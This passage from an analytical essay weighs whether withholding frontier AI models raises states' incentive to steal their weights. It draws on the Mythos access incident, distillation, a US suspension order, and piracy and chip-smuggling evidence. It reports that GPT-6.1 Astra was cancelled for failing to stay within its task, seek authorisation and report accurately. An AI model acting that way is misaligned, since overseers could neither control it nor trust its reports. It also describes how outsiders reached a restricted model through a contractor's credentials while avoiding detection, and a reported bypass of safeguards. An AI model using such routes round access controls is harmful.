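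Xu was also answering a different question, whether Chinese laboratories would stop progressing, while the prediction is about whether distillation of the best American models will stop. Anthropic's experience supports the prediction to some extent, since the company saw no distillation attempts against its restricted models. But the prediction goes too far if it means all distillation, because a developer that restricts one model usually goes on selling others, and a distiller can turn to those, as Z.AI did when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. The distiller loses the difference between the withheld model and the best one it can still query.

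Xu suggested to Nathan Lambert that allowing some distillation might be a good way to keep a competitor behind, on the theory that a student model cannot surpass its teacher. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that theory. A more plausible reason to allow some distillation is that a Chinese company that loses access to Claude has to find or pay for its own source of expert data, which it would keep even if access returned.

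### Claude Mythos and its uninvited users

Claude Mythos Preview is a hard case for the premise because Anthropic withheld it from the public but shared it with selected organisations. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, and limited its use to defensive cybersecurity. It said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to companies including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations, so that they could test and secure their own systems.

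Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Its evidence came from one unnamed person and documentation its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor to locate the model. It reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice.

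Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor. This does not confirm the report, but the live demonstration makes it credible.

According to this account, the forum's users could query Mythos but did not have its weights. Their access depended on going unnoticed, because Anthropic could end it by cancelling the credentials. The leak was therefore unauthorised use of a product rather than covert theft. A state could gain access in the same way, and could be more patient and have worse intentions.

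Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is right, outsiders can gain access to a model through the contractors who test it, before it has any customers. A similar leak occurred in July 2025, when, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

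In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that if a random forum had got in, China already had. His point about the number of people with access is reasonable, but his claim about China is a guess, for which he offered no evidence.

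Still, a foreign service could gain access through any partner by hacking its account or recruiting one of its employees, without touching Anthropic's own network. It could do less with that access than with an open product, because Anthropic can watch a hundred or so organisations much more closely than millions of ordinary customers. A campaign of several million requests would probably stand out, but a few hundred about the software of one target might not. The partner route therefore suits espionage better than collecting training data.

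A state denied access to a model still gets some of the benefit. Mozilla, for instance, used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Firefox users in China receive the repairs too. But the repairs also close holes that Chinese hackers may have been using.

### Asking for access

The most direct way to obtain a restricted model is to ask for it. In April a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff to change the company's policy and let China use Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times broke the story on 12 May. The conversation took place in Singapore at a conference of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, according to Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026). Some Trump administration officials saw the approach as part of a wider effort by Beijing to get the most advanced American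 AI. The Chinese government did not officially make the request, as Arab48 noted in *أنثروبيك" ترفض منح الصين أحدث نماذجها* (2026), although unofficial conversations of this kind often prepare the way for diplomacy.

By August, officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The story reported that they were drawing up responses in case Washington moved against Chinese AI firms, but were not preparing immediate action against Anthropic. At the end of the month Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, accused Claude of covert surveillance and of overstepping limits on user data.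 According to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, it also demanded that the United States show that its AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and auditing rules before any substantive talks.

These complaints are good evidence that Beijing wanted access and could not get it openly. They are weak evidence about whether it had covert access, since a government that did would have every reason to keep complaining. They also suggest a defensive motive. If Mythos can find holes in Chinese networks, Beijing has a reason to want the model even if it never attacks anyone, because it could look for the holes first.

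### The order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyber misuse, to the general public. On 12 June the American government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Until then, DW noted, American export controls had mainly targeted chips and hardware.

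The reasons for the order are less certain. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem.

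Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House had imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a group with links to China had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Fortune reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

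The suspicion therefore rests on one anonymous source, and nobody has published evidence for it. It may still be correct, because officials do not always share intelligence with the company concerned. Even if it is, Semafor's source spoke of access to the model, and Semafor warned of distillation. Nothing in the story suggests that the group took the weights.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government partly relented and allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). A source quoted in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) said they numbered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable later returned to general sale.

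The government's order turned a product on general sale into something close to a withheld model, without the developer's consent. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so distillers could keep querying those. The order was also temporary, and a rival that expects access to return has less reason to risk a break-in than one that thinks it has lost access permanently.

### Waiting, or finding an equal elsewhere

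More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift the June order. In their letter, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. If they are right, a rival without Mythos can get much of its value from a product still on sale or from weights it can legally download.

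The signatories wanted the models back, so they had an interest in playing down the danger. The same month, by contrast, Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The agency declined to comment. Both accounts could be true, because other models might have done as well on the same systems if anyone had tried them. Without that comparison, neither account shows how much a rival loses by going without Mythos in particular.

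Waiting works better for some abilities than for others. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so a rival that wanted general coding and reasoning skills did not have to wait long. A rival that wanted the hacking skills gained much less from the release, because Fable's safeguards block most of that work. That rival has to get around the safeguards, find a developer with weaker ones, or wait until a Chinese laboratory catches up.

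### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fits the premise more closely than Mythos does, since OpenAI had no public product or announced partner programme for it. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It dropped the plan in September for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the requirements for staying within its task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*).

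A state that wanted this particular model could get it only by covert theft, unless some outside tester had a login worth stealing. But it could also wait for a substitute. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale seven weeks after the news of the cancellation, at a standard price 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's. It seems likely that the new model is at least as capable as the cancelled one, though OpenAI's release does not prove it. If it is, a rival that waited now has a comparable product to query, and stealing the cancelled model would have gained it a private copy and access a few weeks earlier.

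The thief would also have acquired the model's faults. An intelligence service needs tools that stay within their orders and accurately report what they have done, and OpenAI had found that this model did neither reliably. An agent with these faults could expose the operation it was meant to carry out in a foreign network. Retraining might correct them, but even with all its data and methods, OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Developers sometimes withhold a model because it works badly, and such a model is worth less to a thief than its position at the frontier suggests.

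A rival state would have the strongest reason to steal a model that works well, gives its owner a large advantage in research and is never followed by a public model of equal strength, though only the developers know whether they have one.

### Limits on Chinese models

Beijing has also been weighing limits on access to China's own models. The Business Times reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of their increasingly powerful systems. Shortly before, Yuyuantantian had proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky they are. Such limits would hurt Beijing politically, because it has used open-weight models to present itself as a champion of widely shared AI and has offered technology and training to developing countries.

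If China closed off its best models, countries that now download them for free would lose one of their main alternatives to American products. American agencies and companies would also have to choose, as Chinese ones did over Mythos, whether to wait, find an equally good model elsewhere, go through someone who has access, or steal the model.

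## How losing the alternative raises the return on theft

A state that cannot rent a model can compare what a break-in might bring with what it would have if it waited or used something else. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *W*, the value to the state of holding the weights
- *A*, the fallback value, or what it can have without covert theft, through the product, distillation, public research and its own work
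- *p*, the chance that an operation succeeds
- *c*, the cost of the operation
- *F*, the expected cost of exposure, which is the chance that someone traces the theft to the state multiplied by the damage this would do

A successful attempt leaves the state with *W* and a failed one leaves it with *A*. On average, then, an attempt yields *pW* + (1 − *p*)*A* and costs *c* + *F*. A state that does nothing has *A*. The difference between the two is the return on intrusion:

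*R* = *p*(*W* − *A*) − *c* − *F*

The gain is *W* − *A* rather than *W* because theft adds only what the state doesn't already have. If a ministry's programmers already use a rented model to write software, a stolen copy that writes the same software adds little beyond privacy and freedom from the provider's rules.

The numbers in the table are invented. They show how the arithmetic works when a developer takes a model off the market and nothing else changes.

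| | On general sale | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights, *W* | 100 | 100 |
| Fallback value, *A* | 60 | 20 |
| Gain from a successful theft, *W* − *A* | 40 | 80 |
| Expected gain at *p* = 0.1 | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of operation and exposure, *c* + *F* | 5 | 5 |
| Return, *R* | −1 | 3 |
| Break-even chance of success | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The last row is (*c* + *F*) / (*W* − *A*), the value of *p* at which the return is zero. Withdrawal doubles the prize, so the operation is worth trying at half the probability of success. A positive return means only that an attempt is better than doing nothing, not that the state has gained from the withdrawal.

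Withdrawal changes the state's decision only if *c* + *F* lies between 4 and 8. If the sum were 2, the state would try to steal the model even while access was on sale, and if it were 20, the state would not try even after withdrawal. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a state that already finds theft nearly worthwhile.

If a theft is discovered, the victim's government could also press developers to close the accounts and resellers that the thief's country relies on. A state that depends on rented models has more to lose from this than a state without them, so withdrawing access before any theft may lower *F* as well as *A*. The table leaves out this effect, which would raise the return further.

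### Putting values on the terms

The victim's loss can be very different from *W*. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years of a successful theft. Firms where the attempted theft failed had no such fall, which is good evidence that the thefts caused it. American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40 per cent over a decade. China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of the cases, yet they found no evidence that its share of the international market grew as a result.

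Kao and Tadepalli treat the export results as less certain than the results for firms, and trade figures would miss any military benefit. They also found that the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, and concluded that espionage does the most harm where the key technologies are well established. AI is nearly the opposite case, because developers replace their best models within months.

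In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Weights alone would also reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how the developer made it. Banerjee sees more value in removing the safeguards, and in early use of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The post's example is an internal OpenAI model that makes such research five times as fast. Banerjee also makes the *W* − *A* comparison in words, arguing that stolen frontier weights are not worth much "on the margin" if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

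Running a spy can be cheap. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) cites the case of Four Pillars, which paid an engineer at its competitor Avery Dennison $160,000 over eight years for research documents and secret adhesive formulas. The arrangement came to light by chance when Avery Dennison hired a former Four Pillars employee. An operation against a leading AI developer would presumably cost far more, but probably still little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop the model.

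The risk of exposure depends on how the thief uses the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into a suspicious foreign product to see whether it ran on that model. If it did, the thief would face a diplomatic dispute and a developer with much tighter security, so it might get only one chance. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a related pattern in a theoretical model of a spy who listens to a target over time. The target detects a spy who acts boldly on what it hears, and grows less suspicious if the spy holds back. A state that keeps a stolen model inside a military laboratory therefore runs a smaller risk than one that builds a public product on it.

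### Lawful alternatives in the economics of crime and espionage

The idea that an offender weighs an illegal gain against a lawful alternative comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in other ways. In his model, the number of offences depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the income available from legal work. Offences fall when that income rises. In Viscusi's simpler version, a person turns to crime if the gains, minus the expected sanctions, exceed the income from a job.

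Becker's model also includes a lawful alternative, and losing it raises the return on crime, as the argument about AI requires. A burglar gives up wages because he cannot work and burgle in the same hour. A state, however, has enough people to distil a model and break into its developer at the same time, and the break-in does not use up its access. The formula instead subtracts *A* because the stolen weights would do much of what access already does. Most of the objections to the premise depend on how much the two overlap, which is a question of fact.

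The evidence moderately supports the idea that lawful alternatives reduce ordinary crime. MacLeod and Rivera (2024), in *Positive Incentives*, cite a growing body of studies finding that income support and employment subsidies can help reduce crime. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of the field, reports that most studies find that a higher probability of punishment deters crime, while the effects of economic factors are less clear. Both sources concern individuals. A government may weigh its options more carefully than an individual thief, or less carefully if rival agencies each want a success to report.

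Economists who model espionage have mostly left out the lawful alternative. In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) study two players who choose their strategies before play begins, one of whom can buy imperfect information about the other's choice. In simple games where each player has two options, they find that the price of the information determines whether the spy buys it but not how much it buys. Spying can also help the target, because a player who knows it is being watched can commit to a course and gain the advantage of moving first. The spy wants to know its opponent's intentions, which it has no lawful way to buy, so its only alternative is to play without the information.

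Grabiszewski and Minor (2019) come closer in *Economic Espionage*, because they ask how foreign thieves respond when a country protects its technology. Stronger counterespionage can increase domestic research and reduce theft, as intended, but it can also reduce research and increase theft. The paper tracks domestic research and foreign theft, but not lawful purchases of the technology.

Chen and colleagues' model is closest to the formula. One firm can make a scientific breakthrough and turn it into a product, while its rival can only do the second step and must infiltrate the first firm to learn of the breakthrough. The rival chooses a probability of infiltration, μ, to maximise μ*W* − *c*(μ), where the cost *c*(μ) rises at an increasing rate with μ. Since the rival cannot make or buy the breakthrough, its fallback is zero and all of *W* is gain.

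The rival in this model also chooses how hard to try, and it spends more when the prize is larger. If the prize is *W* − *A* instead of *W*, a state that was already trying to steal an AI model will put more into the attempt once the developer withdraws the product. In this model, unlike in the formula, the first firm gives up its research sooner if it expects spies, which leaves less to steal. Chen and colleagues show that a bigger reward for the finished product can attract so much espionage that innovation falls.

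Chen and colleagues describe a 2011 model of innovation by Henry and Ponce that includes lawful acquisition but not spying. Its two firms can either imitate an invention at a cost or buy a licence for it. Other work compares theft with a country's own research. Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, conclude that a spying country typically gains despite its targets' countermeasures, partly because its firms save costs. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy think tank, describes espionage as a cheaper but riskier way to innovate for countries that struggle to afford research.

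None of these models lets the same rival choose between a licence and theft. The formula does, but crudely, because it assumes the developer doesn't respond to the rival's choice.

### Uses that no rented model can serve

A hacking unit that wants a model to write malware cannot safely send its requests to an American company. The product is therefore worth little to the unit, and withdrawing it hardly worsens the unit's alternative to theft. Suppose the unit values the weights at 100, access to the product at 10, and having neither at 5. With the other invented numbers unchanged, its return on theft is 4 before the withdrawal and 4.5 after. It attacks in either case, so keeping the model on sale does not protect the developer from this unit.

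Ordinary industrial espionage offers a parallel. Kao and Tadepalli describe how the head of operations at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, passed the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The competitor could have bought Orbit's sprinklers, but it could not have learned from them how Orbit set its prices.

Distillation links public access to American models with secret military use, because the Chinese army can run a distilled Chinese model on its own machines. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of procurement contracts in which the People's Liberation Army sought systems built on DeepSeek models. To the extent that distillation improved those models, the army's alternative to theft depended on American products it never used itself.

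This reply works for general abilities such as coding and reasoning, but much less well for hacking, as Z.AI's failure with Fable and Kimi K3's weak cyber results suggest. The objection is therefore largely right for a security service that mainly wants an offensive tool, and withdrawing a model with strong safeguards changes little for it. The objection is weaker for a government that also considers what a model would do for its industry and research. How much withdrawal matters depends partly on whether the security service or the wider government decides to launch the operation.

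### When access makes theft more useful

A state's engineers who have worked with a model for a year know which tasks it handles well, have built software around it, and can judge whether the next version would be worth stealing. If access raises the value of theft in this way, cutting it off might reduce the incentive to steal.

Economists call two things complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In the invented example, access alone raises the state from 20 to 60, a gain of 40. The table assumes that a state with the weights has 100 whether or not it can also use the product. If having both were worth more than 100, the gain from theft would be that value minus 60 while the product is on sale, and still 80 after it is withdrawn. Withdrawal would therefore reduce the incentive to steal only if having both were worth more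 than 140. Access would then add more than 40 to a state that already holds the weights, which would make access and the weights complements.

Legitimate access seems unlikely to make stolen weights more valuable for most uses, because whoever holds the weights can already do nearly everything the product does. The main exception is updates, which a thief would not receive. Access also helps a state judge whether a model is worth stealing, but a short period of use is enough for that, and published test results provide some of the same information for free.

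CNAS describes China as simultaneously pursuing ways around the limits on its computing power, industrial espionage and distillation. This doesn't show that the three reinforce one another, because a large government with separate agencies will do everything worthwhile, even if one activity makes another somewhat less useful. Chips and stolen weights clearly are complements, because a stolen model needs chips to run on. Distillation and stolen weights overlap far more, because both supply training examples from the same model.

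Legitimate access can also be worth less to a state because it can be withdrawn. In the model of crime in *On the relation between education and crime*, lawful income is uncertain too, and so is access to a rented AI model. A state that saw the June order take Fable 5 away from every customer may heavily discount the access it still has, and want a private copy of a model even while that model is on general sale.

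### Competing targets

An intelligence service has a limited number of skilled operators, so it may pass over a worthwhile target because it has better ones. A target's rank then matters more than whether its return is above zero. Suppose a service can run three operations at a time and its best targets offer returns of 9, 6 and 4. If withdrawing legitimate access raises the return on stealing the model from −1 to 3, the service would still choose the other three. If the third target offered only 2, the service would target the model instead. Becker's theory allows for this kind of choice, since the offences a person commits also depend on the odds and penalties attached to competing offences.

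If nothing else changes, losing the product can only move a model up the list of targets. The objection therefore affects how often withdrawal leads to theft, but not the direction of the effect. It also seems weaker for AI than for most technologies. If CNAS is right that the Chinese Communist Party views AI as central to strategic competition, the leading developers are probably already near the top of the list. Withdrawing a model would then mainly change how many people the service assigns to stealing it.

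When several developers withhold models of similar strength, a rival state needs to steal only one, because once it has that model, the others add little. It can choose the developer with the weakest security. A well-secured company that withholds its model may therefore increase the risk of theft for a less secure one, if the less secure company has a comparable model in its own network.

### Models that nobody has announced

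Viscusi stresses that an offender acts on a subjective estimate of the gains and risks, which may be wrong. Likewise, a state cannot want a model it has never heard of. If the state in the example sees a 50 per cent chance that a stronger internal model exists, and expects to find nothing of value otherwise, its expected gain from attacking a withheld model falls from 8 to 4. Its return falls from 3 to −1, the same as when the model was on sale. The state would have to be more than 62.5 per cent sure that the model exists for the expected return to be positive.

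A developer that withholds a model and says nothing about it thus avoids much of the added incentive for theft. But a state can think a developer worth spying on without knowing about any particular model. In Chen and colleagues' main version, the rival invests in infiltration at the start, when nobody knows whether a breakthrough is possible, and afterwards sees everything the first firm learns as it happens. Infiltration is worth more when a breakthrough is likelier, but it is worth something long before there is anything to steal. AI developers routinely use new models internally before release, so an intelligence service with lasting access to a developer's network can wait for the next one.

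Chen and colleagues also consider a spy that can look only once and must choose when. If it looks too early, there is probably nothing to steal, and if it looks too late, the first firm has already reached the market. An announcement would help such a spy a great deal, because it reveals that the model exists and that the developer has not yet released it.

Developers often make such announcements. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that only the most skilled people were better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it limited access to selected organisations. The claim signalled a high *W*, and the restriction left most states with a low *A*. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within its task and getting authorisation for its actions, which probably made the model less tempting to steal.

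Developers can also hide what they have. Bils and colleagues observe that the threat of spying can lead potential targets to conceal their plans and information. But a company that wants customers, investors and recruits has strong reasons to advertise its best work.

### Measures against distillation

A developer can lower a rival's fallback by keeping a model on sale but making it harder to distil. The rival then gets less from the product, so it gains more from stealing the weights. In the invented example, the return on stealing the released model is negative as long as *A* is above 50. If better defences cut *A* from 60 to 45, the break-even chance of success falls from 12.5 to about 9 per cent and the return rises from −1 to 0.5, which makes a break-in worth trying.

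Developers hide their models' reasoning, check the identity of account holders and run software that scans traffic for signs of distillation. According to Just Security, Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. CNAS groups the warning signs by what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time.

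How much such measures lower *A* depends on how many of the routes they cover, and so far they leave large gaps. Just Security reports that distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. Amazon, which handles requests made to Claude through its cloud service, promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with model providers. CNAS warns that such promises may keep developers from seeing distillation through cloud companies. While these gaps remain, a determined distiller keeps much of its fallback, so the measures add little to the incentive to steal.

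Just Security considers private defences insufficient because distillation offers Chinese companies a high expected benefit at a "near-zero expected cost". It proposes that the American government impose costs in three phases. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so that selling them goods subject to American export controls would require a licence, with a presumption of refusal. An emergency order would then allow the government to ban American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. Full blocking sanctions would follow if the companies did not change their behaviour. Just Security lists economic disruption and Chinese retaliation as risks, but not a shift towards covert theft.

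The phases that restrict chips and cloud computing lower *W* as well as *A*, because a thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. If both fell by 15 in the example, the gain from theft would stay at 40 and the return at −1. Defences that only close accounts lower *A* without lowering *W*, so they increase the gain from theft.

Penalties for distillation may also weaken the deterrent against theft. In Becker's model, offenders switch between offences as the penalties change, and a company already under full sanctions for distillation has little more to lose if it is also caught with stolen weights. A proposal in Just Security would pair each step of pressure with clear conditions for easing it, so a company that might still earn relief would have a reason not to steal. Penalties on DeepSeek or Moonshot would do little to deter a state hacking unit, however, and might give it more to gain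 from theft.

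## What happened when other legal channels were closed

There is no public case of a state stealing an AI model because the developer had stopped selling it, but there is better evidence for other goods and services. Over the past two decades, companies and governments have cut customers off from television programmes, advanced chips and American AI services, all of which could also be obtained illicitly. The evidence is best for television, because economists could count downloads before and after the cut-off.

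### NBC and iTunes

In 2007 the American television network NBC wanted more flexible pricing in Apple's iTunes store, where nearly every television episode sold for the same price. When talks failed, NBC, which had reportedly supplied 40 per cent of the store's video, withdrew. Its older programmes disappeared from the store on 1 December, while ABC, CBS and Fox kept theirs on sale.

Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used those three networks as a comparison group. They collected daily download counts for thousands of episodes from Mininova, then the most popular index of files for the file-sharing system BitTorrent. They compared the two weeks before the withdrawal with the two weeks after it, using this equation:

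log(downloads) = the episode's usual level + α × after + β × after × NBC

"After" is 1 from 2 December and 0 before, and "NBC" is 1 for NBC's episodes and 0 for the others. The term α captures changes that affected every network, such as the approach of Christmas, so β measures the extra change for NBC. This works only if piracy of NBC's episodes would otherwise have followed the same trend as piracy of the others, as it had in the two weeks before.

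After NBC's programmes left iTunes, piracy of them rose by 11.4 per cent more than piracy of the other networks' programmes (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 19.4 per cent). There was no similar increase over the same dates in 2008, when no programmes left the store. The rise was about 48,000 extra downloads a day, compared with the roughly 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. However, the estimate ranges from 13,500 to 77,400, so the extra piracy may have been smaller than the lost sales.

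If the central estimate is right, people obtained more NBC episodes after the withdrawal than before it. Danaher and colleagues' explanation is that a viewer has to learn to use BitTorrent and overcome any scruples only once, after which each further episode takes almost no effort. The supply of pirated episodes also grew, as whole seasons of older programmes such as *Xena: Warrior Princess*, which had been on iTunes but not on Mininova, appeared on Mininova within two weeks.

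After NBC's programmes left iTunes, its DVD box sets sold no better on Amazon, relative to those of the other networks, than they had before. iTunes customers therefore seem to have pirated the programmes or gone without, at least in the short run.

After NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7 per cent relative to other networks' programmes, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The new television season began at the same time and made the data noisier. The result is weak evidence that people who have learned to pirate are slow to return to legal channels.

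### Opening a channel, and blocking one

The same four economists studied the reverse case in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2015). On 6 July 2009 ABC added nine series to Hulu, a free streaming site supported by advertising. Over the next four weeks, piracy of recent episodes of those series was 41 per cent lower than in the previous four weeks, compared with 23 per cent lower for 62 series whose availability on Hulu had not changed. The economists estimated that Hulu reduced piracy of the added series by nearly 20 per cent. Because only nine series were added, the estimate is uncertain (p = 0.13, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in eight if Hulu had no effect). Estimates over shorter periods were similar and somewhat less uncertain.

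*The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search*, by Lu, Rajavi and Dinner, examines a block on Netflix in Indonesia. Netflix opened in 130 countries in January 2016, and three weeks later Indonesia's dominant telecommunications company, which is state-owned, blocked it for lacking a permit. Google searches for pirated copies of Netflix titles rose by 19.7 per cent in Indonesia relative to a weighted mix of 40 other Asian countries where Netflix stayed available, though searches are a less direct measure of piracy than downloads. The difference disappeared when other streaming services became available in Indonesia, which suggests that a lawful substitute can undo the effect of a closure.

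Lu and colleagues also describe a trial in which researchers gave temporary access to a package of film channels to randomly chosen households that actively used BitTorrent and cable television. The households watched more television, but their BitTorrent downloads did not fall significantly. The NBC case may have differed because its iTunes customers had been paying, whereas these households were already pirating. Closing a lawful channel may therefore increase piracy among paying customers more than opening one reduces it among people who already pirate.

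### Advanced chips

American controls on AI chips are a closer parallel to the case of AI models, because the chips are strategically important and their buyers include Chinese AI companies. Nvidia, an American chip designer, held 90 per cent of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to chips designed to fall just below the limits. Nvidia then offered the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted them too.

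Chip smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Researchers at CNAS thought the volume was fairly low in late 2023. For 2024, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has since estimated the total through 2025 in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so that weak and strong chips can be added together. The table gives its estimates beside those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, with 90 per cent ranges.

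| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, then scales that number up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be somewhat reassuring,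 although the two estimates share a few cases.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia alone.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month Washington tightened its export rules. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors allege that he helped set up dummy servers so that an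 American inspector would believe machines already sent to China were still in storage. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

On 1 October authorities announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reported that he is accused of sending servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, which did not then need licences to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. If so, a state turned to an illicit supplier for chips it could not buy openly, and the supplier bore the risk of prison in the US.

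### Whether the H20 ban caused more smuggling

The nearest thing to a test is the period after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. CNAS expected that the restriction could make smuggled chips a much larger share of the chips China acquired. The Financial Times then reported that smugglers had moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. Epoch AI says that grey-market demand appeared to fall after the United States lifted the restriction in July.

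However, the chip that buyers most wanted on the grey market was the B200, which is far stronger than the H20 and had never been legal for Nvidia to sell in China. Some of this smuggling would therefore have happened without the H20 ban. In Epoch AI's yearly figures, smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, because smugglers had stronger chips to sell. Epoch AI attributes the growth partly to the change in controls, which seems right, but the data can't show how much of the growth the change caused.

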